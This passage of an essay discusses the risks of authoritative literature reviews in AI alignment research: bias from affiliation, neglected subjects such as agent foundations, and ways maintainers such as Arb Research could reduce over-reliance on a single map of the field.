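The main drawback is that one person's choices can become everyone's starting point. McMahan points out that another reviewer would have chosen different central works, and that reviews could reinforce existing barriers, such as those based on gender or race. In alignment the more obvious barrier is affiliation, since people who compile databases often begin with organizations they know. Unfashionable subjects are also at risk of being left out. BlueDot's main course no longer covers agent foundations, and a newcomer or funder who relied on a single map that also omitted it might never learn that it exists. This would do more damage than a few lost citations, because small fields depend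 on a few grants and new recruits.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want to connect safety and ethics through shared problems without merging the two fields, since a forced synthesis could weaken independent lines of research. *Towards Integrated Alignment* similarly calls for more communication between alignment's subfields, but also for using quite different methods together, so that one can catch what another misses.

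Alignment currently seems to have too little common structure. It has many small groups, no agreed categories, and no review authoritative enough to draw everyone to the same few papers. Another good review would therefore probably help more than it hurt. The risk of harm would grow if a large funder or the main training course relied on a single review, because researchers would have a strong reason to fit their work into its categories.

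Maintainers can reduce this risk without producing several complete maps. Arb Research already publishes its list of candidate links, so readers can look for work that didn't make the final review. Changing the editor every few years would also help, since a new editor is more likely to question the old categories. Reviewers could also note which papers come from the same group of collaborators because, if Kang's results apply to alignment, five papers that agree are weaker evidence when the same group wrote them all.
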